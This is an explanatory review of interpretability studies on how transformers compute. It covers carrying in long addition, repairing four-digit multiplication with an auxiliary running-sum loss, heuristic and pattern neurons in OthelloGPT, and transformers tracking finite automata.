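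where r is the number and s the size of the unit. With logarithms to base 10, 110 cm against 1.2 m gives 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. A model could instead rely on two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In this case the cues point in opposite directions.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Accuracy was high when the margin was large and dropped sharply near zero. They then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other when comparing metric lengths. Each figure is the share of the variation in preference that the predictor explained:

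| Predictor | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The key contrast is between the last two rows. The exact differences add up to the margin, so a model that used them precisely would always be right. But on close comparisons, a predictor that uses only the direction of each difference matches the model's answers far better than one that uses the exact differences, which shows that the model does something cruder. The researchers also steered the answers more reliably by intervening on activations for differences in number and unit than on those for each quantity's size on a common scale. That result alone doesn't favour the crude rule, because a precise calculation could use the same differences.

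Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if following it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues define heuristics by what single neurons do. A "bag of heuristics" is therefore not quite the same finding in the two studies.

### Carrying in long sums

Models that write a long sum from left to right face a difficulty that the column method avoids. They have to write each digit before writing the digits to its right, which may produce a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B handles this, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a *carry potential* for each position as

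Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. The potential at the hundreds place is then 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1, and since the hundreds column adds up to 5, the first digit is 6.

On a two-dimensional map of the model's last-layer activations, this quantity changed smoothly instead of jumping from one carry to the next. Wrong answers mostly lay in the sparse regions between digits. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If Φ is 1.51, a small error doesn't change the carry, but if Φ is 1.98, a small error can raise the carry from 1 to 2 and make the digit too large by one. On this account, the model uses an approximate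 rule that tends to fail when Φ is close to a whole number.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found errors in just those places in much larger models. They asked each model for 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits and told it to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the wrong answers:

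| Model | Errors explained by carrying or misalignment | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Newer models have superseded all six, so these error rates don't describe current models. They have also superseded most of the models whose internals researchers have examined, including GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3.

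The first kind of mistake is a *close carry* error, in which the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These are exactly the cases where Φ is within 0.1 of the point at which the carry changes from 0 to 1, so a noisy estimate of Φ would produce this pattern. The match suggests that the model uses such an estimate, but Bie and colleagues looked only at outputs, and Wen and colleagues looked inside only a small model.

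Close carry errors seem to occur largely independently. If each close carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02 and n = 15, typical for a 75-digit sum, this probability is about 74%. The formula fitted several of the models well, especially Gemma, though some made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, it might begin to write the answer to 5555550 + 123456. These errors depend partly on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. But the models that read one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall.

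Nikankin and colleagues think that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, and in multi-digit multiplication, diagnosing the failure did lead to a fix. Wen and colleagues tried to correct errors in long sums while the model runs. They use probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the model's activations, and check whether the two agree with the digit it is about to write. They report a significant gain in accuracy, which suggests that the right information is often present when the model writes the wrong digit. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was allowed to run code. It usually wrote a short Python script and did far better than the other models, but it still made mistakes when it skipped the script or copied the result incorrectly.

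## Multiplication, where finding the fault led to a repair

Multiplication involves larger carries than addition, and small transformers often fail at it when they have to write the answer without intermediate steps. The intended computation is any procedure that gives the exact product of two four-digit numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared a model that fails with one that succeeds, found a quantity that the failing model lacked, and trained a new model to compute that quantity.

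### Why the middle digits are hard

Take 4738 × 6295 = 29,825,710. Each digit of the answer comes from a column of products, plus the carry from the column before:

| Place | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8×5 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Tens | 8×9 + 3×5 | 4 | 91 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 8×2 + 3×9 + 7×5 | 9 | 87 | 7 |
| Thousands | 8×6 + 3×2 + 7×9 + 4×5 | 8 | 145 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 3×6 + 7×2 + 4×9 | 14 | 82 | 2 |
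| Hundred thousands | 7×6 + 4×2 | 8 | 58 | 8 |
| Millions | 4×6 | 5 | 29 | 9 |
| Ten millions | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, the running sum for digit k is

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry. The digit to write is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the next carry is ĉₖ/10 rounded down. The thousands digit therefore needs four products of its own and a carry that depends on six more.

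The ones digit depends only on the 8 and the 5. The first digit can depend on every input digit, but a rough estimate narrows it down. A number in the four thousands times one in the six thousands lies between 24 and 35 million, so the answer starts with 2 or 3. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured how much the input digits reveal about each output digit, and found that language models such as GPT-3 learn these patterns for both the first and last digits. The rule for the ones digit is always correct, so it belongs to the intended computation, while the estimate of the first digit is a heuristic.

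### The model that stalled

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 problems. They wrote all numbers backwards, ones digit first, so that the model could work out the carries in order. The model saw only problems and answers. After training, it got about 81% of individual digits right, but only about 1% of whole products.

The loss for each digit showed where the model got stuck. It quickly learned the ones digit, the tens digit and the first digit, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between, although by then no other digits were left to improve. A model with twelve layers and eight heads stalled in the same way.

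The model learned the digits that depend on little of the input, then made no further progress. Because it failed on its training data too, this isn't quite a shortcut.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, saw a similar order when they trained transformers to multiply a long number by a single digit. The models learned the answer's outer digits first and the middle digits last. Zhao and colleagues think that models first learn the strongest correlations between input and output digits, which would help explain the stall. Knowing three of the four products in the thousands column above isn't enough to work out the digit, because the missing product can change it completely. Learning part of the sum therefore hardly lowers the loss.

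### Training with steps that disappear

The successful model had the same structure, but Bai and colleagues trained it with *implicit chain of thought*. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a version in which the model first learns to write these steps. For 12 × 34, it writes 48 and 360 before 408. The researchers then remove the first token of the steps and continue training, then remove the next, until the model has to go straight from the problem to the answer.

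With this method, GPT-2 Small got 100% of four-digit products right, compared with 29% when it had never seen the steps. It also got 99% of nine-digit products right, and was about eleven times faster than a version that wrote the steps out. (The 29% also shows that the failure of ordinary training is less complete in some set-ups than in others.)

Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens after each pass through the data, and their two-layer model reached 100% accuracy. Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit multiplication, and the first model failed because of how it was trained.

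### How the successful model keeps its partial products

To see which inputs each model used, Bai and colleagues replaced one digit of a problem at random and measured how the logits of each answer digit changed. They did this 1,000 times for each pair of input and answer digits. The successful model's answer digits responded to the input digits they should depend on. In the ordinary model, many of these effects were missing for the middle digits.

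They then trained linear probes to predict the running sum ĉₖ from the residual stream in the last layer, just after the attention heads. The probes were much more accurate on the successful model than on the ordinary one.

The attention patterns suggest how the successful model assembles the sum. Each first-layer head attends to only two digits at a time, one from each number, and stores the result at the position the model is processing. Second-layer heads later collect these results from several positions. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving partial products, and call the pattern an attention tree.

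In the example above, the hundreds digit depends on 7×5, 3×9 and 8×2. The model reads the problem backwards, as 8 3 7 4 × 5 9 2 6. At the 5, first-layer heads attend to 7 and 5. At the 2, one head attends to 3 and 9, and another to 8 and 2. When the model writes the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to those two positions, and to others that hold the digit pairs needed for the carry.

Strictly speaking, a head that attends to 3 and 9 does not output 27. If it gives the 3 a share α of its attention, its output is roughly

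αA₃ + (1 − α)B₉

where A₃ and B₉ are fixed vectors for the two digits. When the researchers plotted these outputs, they found ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and inside each cluster ten smaller ones for the second digit. The output thus identifies the pair, which is enough for a later component to work out the product. Bai and colleagues did not trace that later step, and they call their account partial. They also found that the model represents digits with waves of length 2, 5 and 10, much as other models do for addition.

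The digit replacements are causal evidence that the successful model uses the right inputs. The evidence for the attention tree is weaker because it rests on attention patterns averaged over many problems. The researchers did not patch a different pair into one of the storage positions to see whether the answer changed to match.

### The added loss

The running sum was a natural target for a repair. It combines everything the model needs from the current column and all earlier ones, and both the digit and the next carry follow from it. The probes could read it well from the model that worked and poorly from the one that didn't. So Bai and colleagues went back to ordinary training, without any written steps, and added a second loss that rewards the model for having the running sum in its activations:

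total loss = usual loss + λ · average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²

Here zₖ is a linear prediction of the running sum from the output of a second-layer head, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The average covers two heads and all eight answer digits. In the example, when the model is about to write the thousands digit, the target is 5 for the usual loss and 145 for the added loss.

With this addition, the two-layer model got 99% of the products right. It learned the outer digits first, as before, but then worked inwards and learned the rest.

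The added loss probably helps because it rewards partial progress. A model that has computed only 48 and 63 among the products in the thousands column is much closer to 145 than one that has computed neither, even if it is no better at predicting the 5. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation, or compare the running sum with other targets, such as the carry alone. The repair therefore shows that supplying the running sum helped, but not that it was the only target that would have.

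The repaired model also developed an attention tree, though not exactly the same one. One of its second-layer heads attended at once to all the digits needed for an answer digit, so the same training target can lead to somewhat different mechanisms.

### A reply that blames the layout

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to *long-range dependency*, meaning that a middle digit depends on many input digits, some of them far away in the sequence. Wei argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (March 2026) that this diagnosis is wrong. In long multiplication as taught to children, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry. According to Wei, the long distances appear only because researchers write the digits in a single line and have a model process them in a fixed number of layers.

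Wei arranged binary multiplication on a grid instead. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At every step, the values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where they add up. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. A cell never needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours.

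A *neural cellular automaton*, a small network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell, learned this procedure with only 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits (more than a thousand decimal digits). By comparison, Bai and colleagues tested their models only on four-digit numbers.

But the automaton had much more help than Bai's models. Its grid already contains every partial product, whereas Bai's models had to learn which digits to multiply. Wei also trained the automaton on single steps, with the correct next state of the whole grid as the target, so the training data showed each step of the procedure. Wei did not test decimal carrying, which is more complex than binary carrying.

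The layout can't be the whole explanation either. Wei gave the same grid and the same training to three versions of a transformer and two other kinds of network. All of them learned to predict single steps perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat the step many times on larger grids. Wei argues that the layout and the architecture have to suit each other.

The two findings are compatible. Wei shows that multiplication can be broken into local steps, and that a network built for such steps can learn a rule that works at every length tested. Bai and colleagues show what a transformer lacked when it read the digits in a line, a setting in which Wei agrees that the long-range dependency is real.

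### Changing the layout for an ordinary transformer

Layout matters for transformers too. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit problems, without written steps or an added loss. It got 1% of the products right in its one run with the usual format, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with a space between the digits. The gap is far too large for having only one run in the usual format to matter much.

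They suggest that each space gives the model a free position where it can prepare the next digit. At these positions, the activations formed a ring ordered by the size of the carry. The researchers then ran the kind of patching test that is missing for the attention tree. They copied the activation at the space from one problem to another with a different carry but, in most cases, the same sum of products in a column. In up to 84% of cases, one middle digit changed to the value implied by the new carry. The effect was weaker for some other digits because the model still held part of the carry at a neighbouring position.

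Earlier researchers had found other ways to train transformers on the task. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small on 300,000 problems with numbers of one to five digits. Its accuracy on four-digit products was:

| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% |
| Answer written backwards | 28% |
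| Numbers padded with zeros to equal length | 73% |
| Both changes | 100% |

Trained on longer numbers, the model was almost perfect up to twelve digits.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, found that a deeper model that wrote its answers backwards got 8.7% of five-digit products right. When they added more easy problems to the training data, in which the second number had at most one nonzero digit, accuracy rose to 99.9%. In a problem such as 4738 × 0005, each column has a single product, so a model can learn to multiply and carry before it has to add several products.

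Other transformers have learned the task from problems and answers alone. These results contradict a stronger version of the diagnosis in *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, the UChicago Data Science Institute's article about the work of Bai and colleagues. The article describes the ordinary model as trapped no matter how long it trains or how large it is, which holds for the few models Bai and colleagues trained, with their data and format.

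There may still be a limit for very long numbers. Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, studied a simplified transformer in which each head can read only a fixed number of positions. They proved that with a fixed number of layers and heads, accuracy on the middle digits falls towards guessing as the numbers grow, whichever end the model starts from and even if it sees all the correct earlier digits. The theorem does not cover ordinary attention, which can draw on every position at once, but it suggests that an attention tree whose heads each read a few positions would not extend to arbitrarily long numbers. Wei's automaton avoids the problem by taking more steps for longer numbers.

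### What the designer has to know

Because people already know how to multiply, Bai and colleagues could write down the correct running sum for every training problem. They acknowledge that their added loss is specific to this task. Implicit chain of thought needs similar knowledge, since someone has to supply the steps before training can remove them, and Wei's method needs the correct result of every step.

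Looking inside the successful model helped confirm that the running sum was worth supplying, but the researchers had derived it from the arithmetic before they trained a probe to find it. But for a task such as judging whether one sentence implies another, nobody has an agreed list of intermediate values to train on. A designer who uses spaces, padding and easy examples needs to know how to present the problem, but not what the model should compute at each digit.

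## A model that predicts legal Othello moves

To repair multiplication, researchers had to know which intermediate value a correct procedure computes. They also know this for the board game Othello, where the value is the position of the discs. OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, predicts a legal next move from a list of moves, without ever receiving the board. The intended computation is to work out the board from the moves and then apply Othello's rules to it. OthelloGPT does represent the board and use it. Researchers dispute how it gets from the moves to the board and from the board to a legal move, because many of its neurons apply narrow rules that cover only a few squares.

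### The game and the model

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it encloses at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All the enclosed discs then change colour. For example, if white has discs on B4 and C4 (row letter, then column number) and black has one on D4, black can play on A4, which turns B4 and C4 black. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves shows which squares are occupied but doesn't directly show who owns them.

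In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each of the 60 playable squares as a token, with no information about how the squares were arranged. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the model had not just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C4, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

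### A board in the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When the labels were "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "theirs" and "empty", linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most common colour for a square at that point in the game. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and no fixed direction in the activations stands for black.

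A probe could do fairly well by identifying who played on each square and ignoring every change of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared probes with move summaries that leave out these changes. It found that the evidence that the model represents the board was strongest with the "mine" and "theirs" labels.

To test whether the model uses this board, Nanda and colleagues edited it with

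x′ = x + αp

where x is the residual stream, p is the probe's direction for the new state of one square, and α sets the strength of the edit. The model should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Without the edit, its predictions had an average of 2.72 errors when judged by the edited board, and with the edit only 0.10. Li and colleagues had earlier made similar edits by a more complicated method, and these worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. This is good causal evidence that OthelloGPT uses the board.

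The model's internal board may not explain every prediction. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the game goes on, fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in this part of the game, so the model seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

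### A rule about four squares

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* is a case study of how the model works out who owns a disc. It traces one rule:

If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

This is a sensible guess. The player who has just moved is now the opponent, and A4 often captures the discs directly below it.

A single neuron in layer 1 carries out the rule (OthelloGPT's layers are numbered 0 to 7). One neuron in layer 0 activates when A4 is the latest move and pushes the layer-1 neuron to activate. Another layer-0 neuron activates when B4 is still empty and suppresses the layer-1 neuron. Three attention heads supply the information about B4. The study did not trace how the model checks C4.

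The rule is a heuristic because it does not depend on who owned the discs or the direction of A4's capture. If A4 captured discs along row A instead, B4 may still be "mine". In 13 of the 50 games examined, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "theirs" after A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive, as the rule requires. In the other seven, at least one of the discs was "mine", but the neuron activated anyway and pushed the model towards the wrong board.

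Later layers corrected the mistake. In all seven games, the probes showed the right owner by layer 4. In one game, B4 and C4 appeared as "theirs" in layer 2, as uncertain in layer 3 and as "mine" in layer 4.

The researchers inferred this mechanism from the model's weights and activations, without ablating the neuron. In the position they first examined, the rule explained only 20 to 25% of the model's change from uncertain to "theirs" on C4. The neuron also doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board, so the model would need other neurons for other squares. The researchers' best guess is that OthelloGPT combines a great many such rules, much as some language models seem to do in arithmetic, but they don't rule out that it has also learned a compact algorithm.

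### From the board to the legal moves

The same researchers also studied the second half of the task. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs has the empty square at one end and one of the player's own discs at the other. They count 1,036 such patterns, but only 960 can occur in a game, because the other 76 are for the four centre squares, which are never empty.

In the second half of the network, 610 neurons each detected a group of patterns that make one particular move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 boards. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all the patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that respond to more than one move raised the coverage to 90.6%.

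Ablating these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other squares. The effect is in the expected direction but small, so no single neuron is very important. In layer 7, the last layer, ablation raised the probability by an average of 15%. The researchers suspect that this layer evens out the probabilities, because a model trained on random moves does best when it gives every legal move the same probability.

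Other neurons responded to the number of moves played, whatever the moves were. These neurons could support another heuristic, since corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game and often legal later. But the researchers did not test how the model uses them.

Of these three kinds of neuron, pattern neurons give the weakest support to the idea of a bag of heuristics. A pattern neuron checks a condition that makes a move legal, so it implements a narrow but correct part of the intended rule. The A4 rule is sometimes false, and the move number is at best a statistical hint.

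### Describing neurons automatically

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to automate the search for rules. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation through a series of at most four yes-or-no questions, which can be about the state of a square, the latest move or which discs have just changed colour. A path through the tree gives a readable rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (with columns numbered from 0).

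They scored each tree by

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the tree) / (variance of the activation)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a tree that does no better than always predicting the average. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had a tree with R² above 0.7. The other 1,135 may follow longer rules, or take part in computations that no single neuron shows.

When the researchers replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons instead, especially in layers 5 and 6, so the trees capture much of what these neurons contribute.

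A second test asked whether the neurons for a pattern matter only for that pattern. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make it legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They ablated the neurons that their trees linked to the first pattern, then compared positions that contained only the first pattern with positions that contained only the second. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board:

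| Effect on the square's probability | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without the neurons, and Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found. For the squares next to the centre, the two kinds of position differed less.

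They also tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board by removing the directions used by the layer-5 probe and training a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than guessing among three states, so if there is a second copy, a linear probe can't read it.

OthelloGPT almost always plays legal moves, so there is little to repair, and researchers mainly use it to test their methods. Singh and colleagues released a tool that lists the neurons for a given rule, so others can check whether their methods find the same neurons.

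### Copying colours forward

Some of the model's computation does not look like a set of rules for particular patterns. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) examines the attention heads, most of which attend either to the player's own moves or to the opponent's. The heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and those on which the disc changed colour. In one game, the model represented the disc on D3 as white at move 18, although the disc had turned black at move 16. At the next move, the heads copied the colour from move 16 and corrected the mistake.

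An approximation based on this mechanism agreed 82% of the time with the colours that the real attention layers produced, and up to 97% for some squares and layers. Singh and colleagues cite this mechanism as one that their trees can't capture, because it carries ownership from move to move.

Maar then tried to explain how the MLP layers compute which discs change colour. The theory used one family of rules, each defined by a disc at the end of a line, a direction and the number of discs in between. Many neurons seemed to fit a rule. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. If the theory were right, the model should still have changed the correct discs. But it did no better than with every neuron replaced, except in later layers, where the test kept many neurons anyway.

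Maar calls this mild evidence against the view that single neurons follow interpretable rules. The evidence is mild because the test covered only this family of rules and used a loose standard for matching neurons to them. Maar also says the code may contain a bug.

### Would an algorithm look any different?

Critics of the bag-of-heuristics reading object that a network like OthelloGPT could not run an algorithm the way a person does. A person updates the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in a row. OthelloGPT has eight layers, which process all the moves in parallel.

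Suppose the model finishes computing the board for move 18 in layer 5. When it processes move 19, only layers 6 and 7 can read that finished board, and by then the board for move 19 should be finished too. The model therefore can't have one component that computes which discs change colour from the finished previous board. It has to work from partly computed boards. An early guess that later layers correct, like the A4 rule, may be close to the best a network with this architecture can do.

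Addition gives a clear example of how an algorithm changes when it has to run in parallel. The column method passes a carry from one column to the next, so longer numbers take more steps. A *constant-depth adder* works out all the carries at once. In binary, let gᵢ mean that both digits in column i are 1, so the column produces a carry by itself. Let pᵢ mean that at least one of them is 1, so the column passes on any carry it receives. Counting columns from the right, starting at 0,

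carry into column 3 = g₂ or (p₂ and g₁) or (p₂ and p₁ and g₀)

For 0111 + 0001, column 0 produces a carry and columns 1 and 2 pass it on, so the last term is true and the answer is 1000. Every other column has a formula of the same form. Longer numbers need more checks but no more steps, as long as one check can take any number of inputs.

Someone who examined the parts of this adder one at a time would find a long list of local rules, such as a part that is active when column 0 has two 1s and columns 1 and 2 each have at least one. No part would look like the column method, yet the adder is always right, and one short formula generates all of its parts. Similarly, when an ordinary program checks for legal moves with a few nested loops, the processor carries out a long series of local checks, and the algorithm is hard to see without the source code. Researchers have also proved that shallow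 networks can reproduce many other step-by-step processes exactly.

This is a strong objection to any argument that a model has no algorithm because it uses local rules. It applies best to the pattern neurons, because a complete set of them would be the legality rule written out for each square. It applies less well to the A4 rule, which can give wrong answers, while every part of the adder is always correct. But some wrong answers may be unavoidable when working from unfinished boards.

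### Evidence that could separate the two readings

If the neurons carry out an algorithm, a few formulas, shifted to different squares on the board, should predict what most of them do, including neurons that nobody has examined. The evidence is encouraging for legal moves, since one definition generates the patterns and neurons in three layers cover at least three quarters of those patterns. For changes of colour, Maar tried a similarly compact description and it failed. The model's computation of legal moves therefore looks more like an algorithm than its computation of colour changes, though someone may still find a better description of the latter.

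The model's rare illegal moves could also help show whether it relies on a collection of separately learned rules. If it does, those moves should occur mostly in unusual positions that the rules cover badly. The A4 study proposed checking this. Another option is to change the network. If the lack of sequential steps forces OthelloGPT to guess, a deeper model, or one that receives the board directly, should need such rules less.

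The adder could also be tested on longer numbers, because an algorithm has to work at every size. OthelloGPT can't be tested this way because it has tokens for only one size of board. No test could disprove the bag-of-heuristics reading if it allows any number of heuristics, since any network can be described as a sum of enough simple functions. Supporters of this reading need to say how many rules they expect and how the rules combine.

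### Learning a new task from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use an *inductive bias probe*, which trains a model further on a small dataset and examines how it generalises. Despite its name, the method does not probe the model's activations. If a model has learned to use the board to guide its generalisation, it should treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same board.

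The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and computed two scores:

same-board score = P(same prediction, given the same board)

different-board score = 1 − P(same prediction, given different boards)

They rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Their transformer had 12 layers, and after training on Othello games its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. They compared it with a transformer that had not trained on Othello:

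| Transformer | Same board | Different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Training on Othello seems to have made the model group boards by their legal moves, but it did not make the model more likely to generalise by the board. The different-board score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. This makes sense because the training loss at each move depends only on which moves are legal.

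Vafa and colleagues see this as support for the view that the model relies on heuristics. The result is evidence about generalisation, but weaker evidence about how the model computes legal moves. A model could work out the board with an exact algorithm and still represent the legal moves most prominently in its last layers, where further training would easily use them. The test was also narrow, using 210 ten-move openings that all play the same moves in different orders and reach the same board.

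Training on Othello did help on more natural tasks. It raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when the new task was to say which player had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% when it was to say which half of the board held more of black's discs. The model can therefore carry information about the board over to a new task, even though it doesn't generalise by the exact board when the labels are random.

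### One board for several games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a move changes only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line. In another, enclosed discs disappear, and players can move next to any of their own discs. A third variant keeps the normal rules but changes which square each token stands for.

The models represented the boards of the two games in related ways. Probe directions learned on one game worked nearly as well for editing the board in the other as directions learned on that game. With scrambled tokens, the directions for the two games looked unrelated, but a single rotation in each layer made them match almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.68 for random directions. The board representation is therefore not tied to particular tokens.

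Some lists of moves are legal under two sets of rules but lead to different boards. For normal Othello and the variant that changes only the outermost discs, Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the middle layers that selects which rules to apply. Of the probability the model assigned to moves legal in only one of the two games, 48% was on normal Othello's moves. Steering the circuit in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering it in the other lowered it to 1%.

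The shared board is evidence against the model having an unrelated set of rules for every game. It doesn't show how the model computes that board, since many local rules could produce results in the same form. The models also represented a second board only where training had made it useful. In the variant with disappearing discs, random games almost never stay legal under normal rules beyond about 12 moves. On the rare move lists that did, probes read the normal board with about 99% accuracy, but the variant's board with only 67%.

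## Keeping track of a changing state

Suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row and someone keeps rearranging them. To say where each cup ends up, a person would update the arrangement after every move. That is the intended computation:

new state = δ(old state, move)

where δ is a fixed rule. A system with a limited number of states and a rule of this kind is a *finite automaton*. The cups have six states, one for each arrangement.

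A model's fixed number of layers complicates the dispute over OthelloGPT's local rules, and it matters here too. If each layer handled one move, a 12-layer model could track the cups for only 12 moves. For the cup task, however, researchers can prove how many layers are needed and predict what different methods would look like inside a model.

### Many moves in a few layers

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut", or *computational shortcut*, to mean a set of networks, one for each number of moves T, that track an automaton exactly and whose depth grows more slowly than T. Unlike the shortcuts in earlier cases, this kind can be right on every input, and it is then only an unfamiliar way of doing what the model's makers intended.

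The basic method is to combine moves instead of updating states. Take these four moves, starting from ABC:

| Move | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cups | BAC |
| Move the first cup to the end | ACB |
| Swap the last two cups | ABC |
| Swap the first two cups | BAC |

The first two moves together have the same effect as swapping the last two cups. The other two together move the last cup to the front. Neither result depends on the starting arrangement, so a network can work out both at the same time. It then combines them. Swapping the last two cups turns ABC into ACB, and moving the last cup to the front gives BAC. Each round of combining doubles the number of moves covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 moves. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can track any finite automaton in this way, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of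 T.

Some automata need only a constant number of layers. The simplest example is a light switch, which is on after an odd number of presses. An attention head can add up all the presses at once, and the MLP can then compute whether the total is odd. For more complicated cases, Liu and colleagues used the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, which splits automata into simpler ones. *Solvable* automata split into just two kinds of part: counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. A single transformer layer can run either kind, and the number of layers needed depends on how many states the automaton has, not on the number of moves. But in their construction, the width can grow exponentially with the number of states.

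The rearrangements of three or four objects form a solvable group, but those of five do not. Liu and colleagues proved that no constant number of layers is enough for a transformer of reasonable width and numerical precision to keep track of rearrangements of five objects, unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which theorists believe to be different, are the same.

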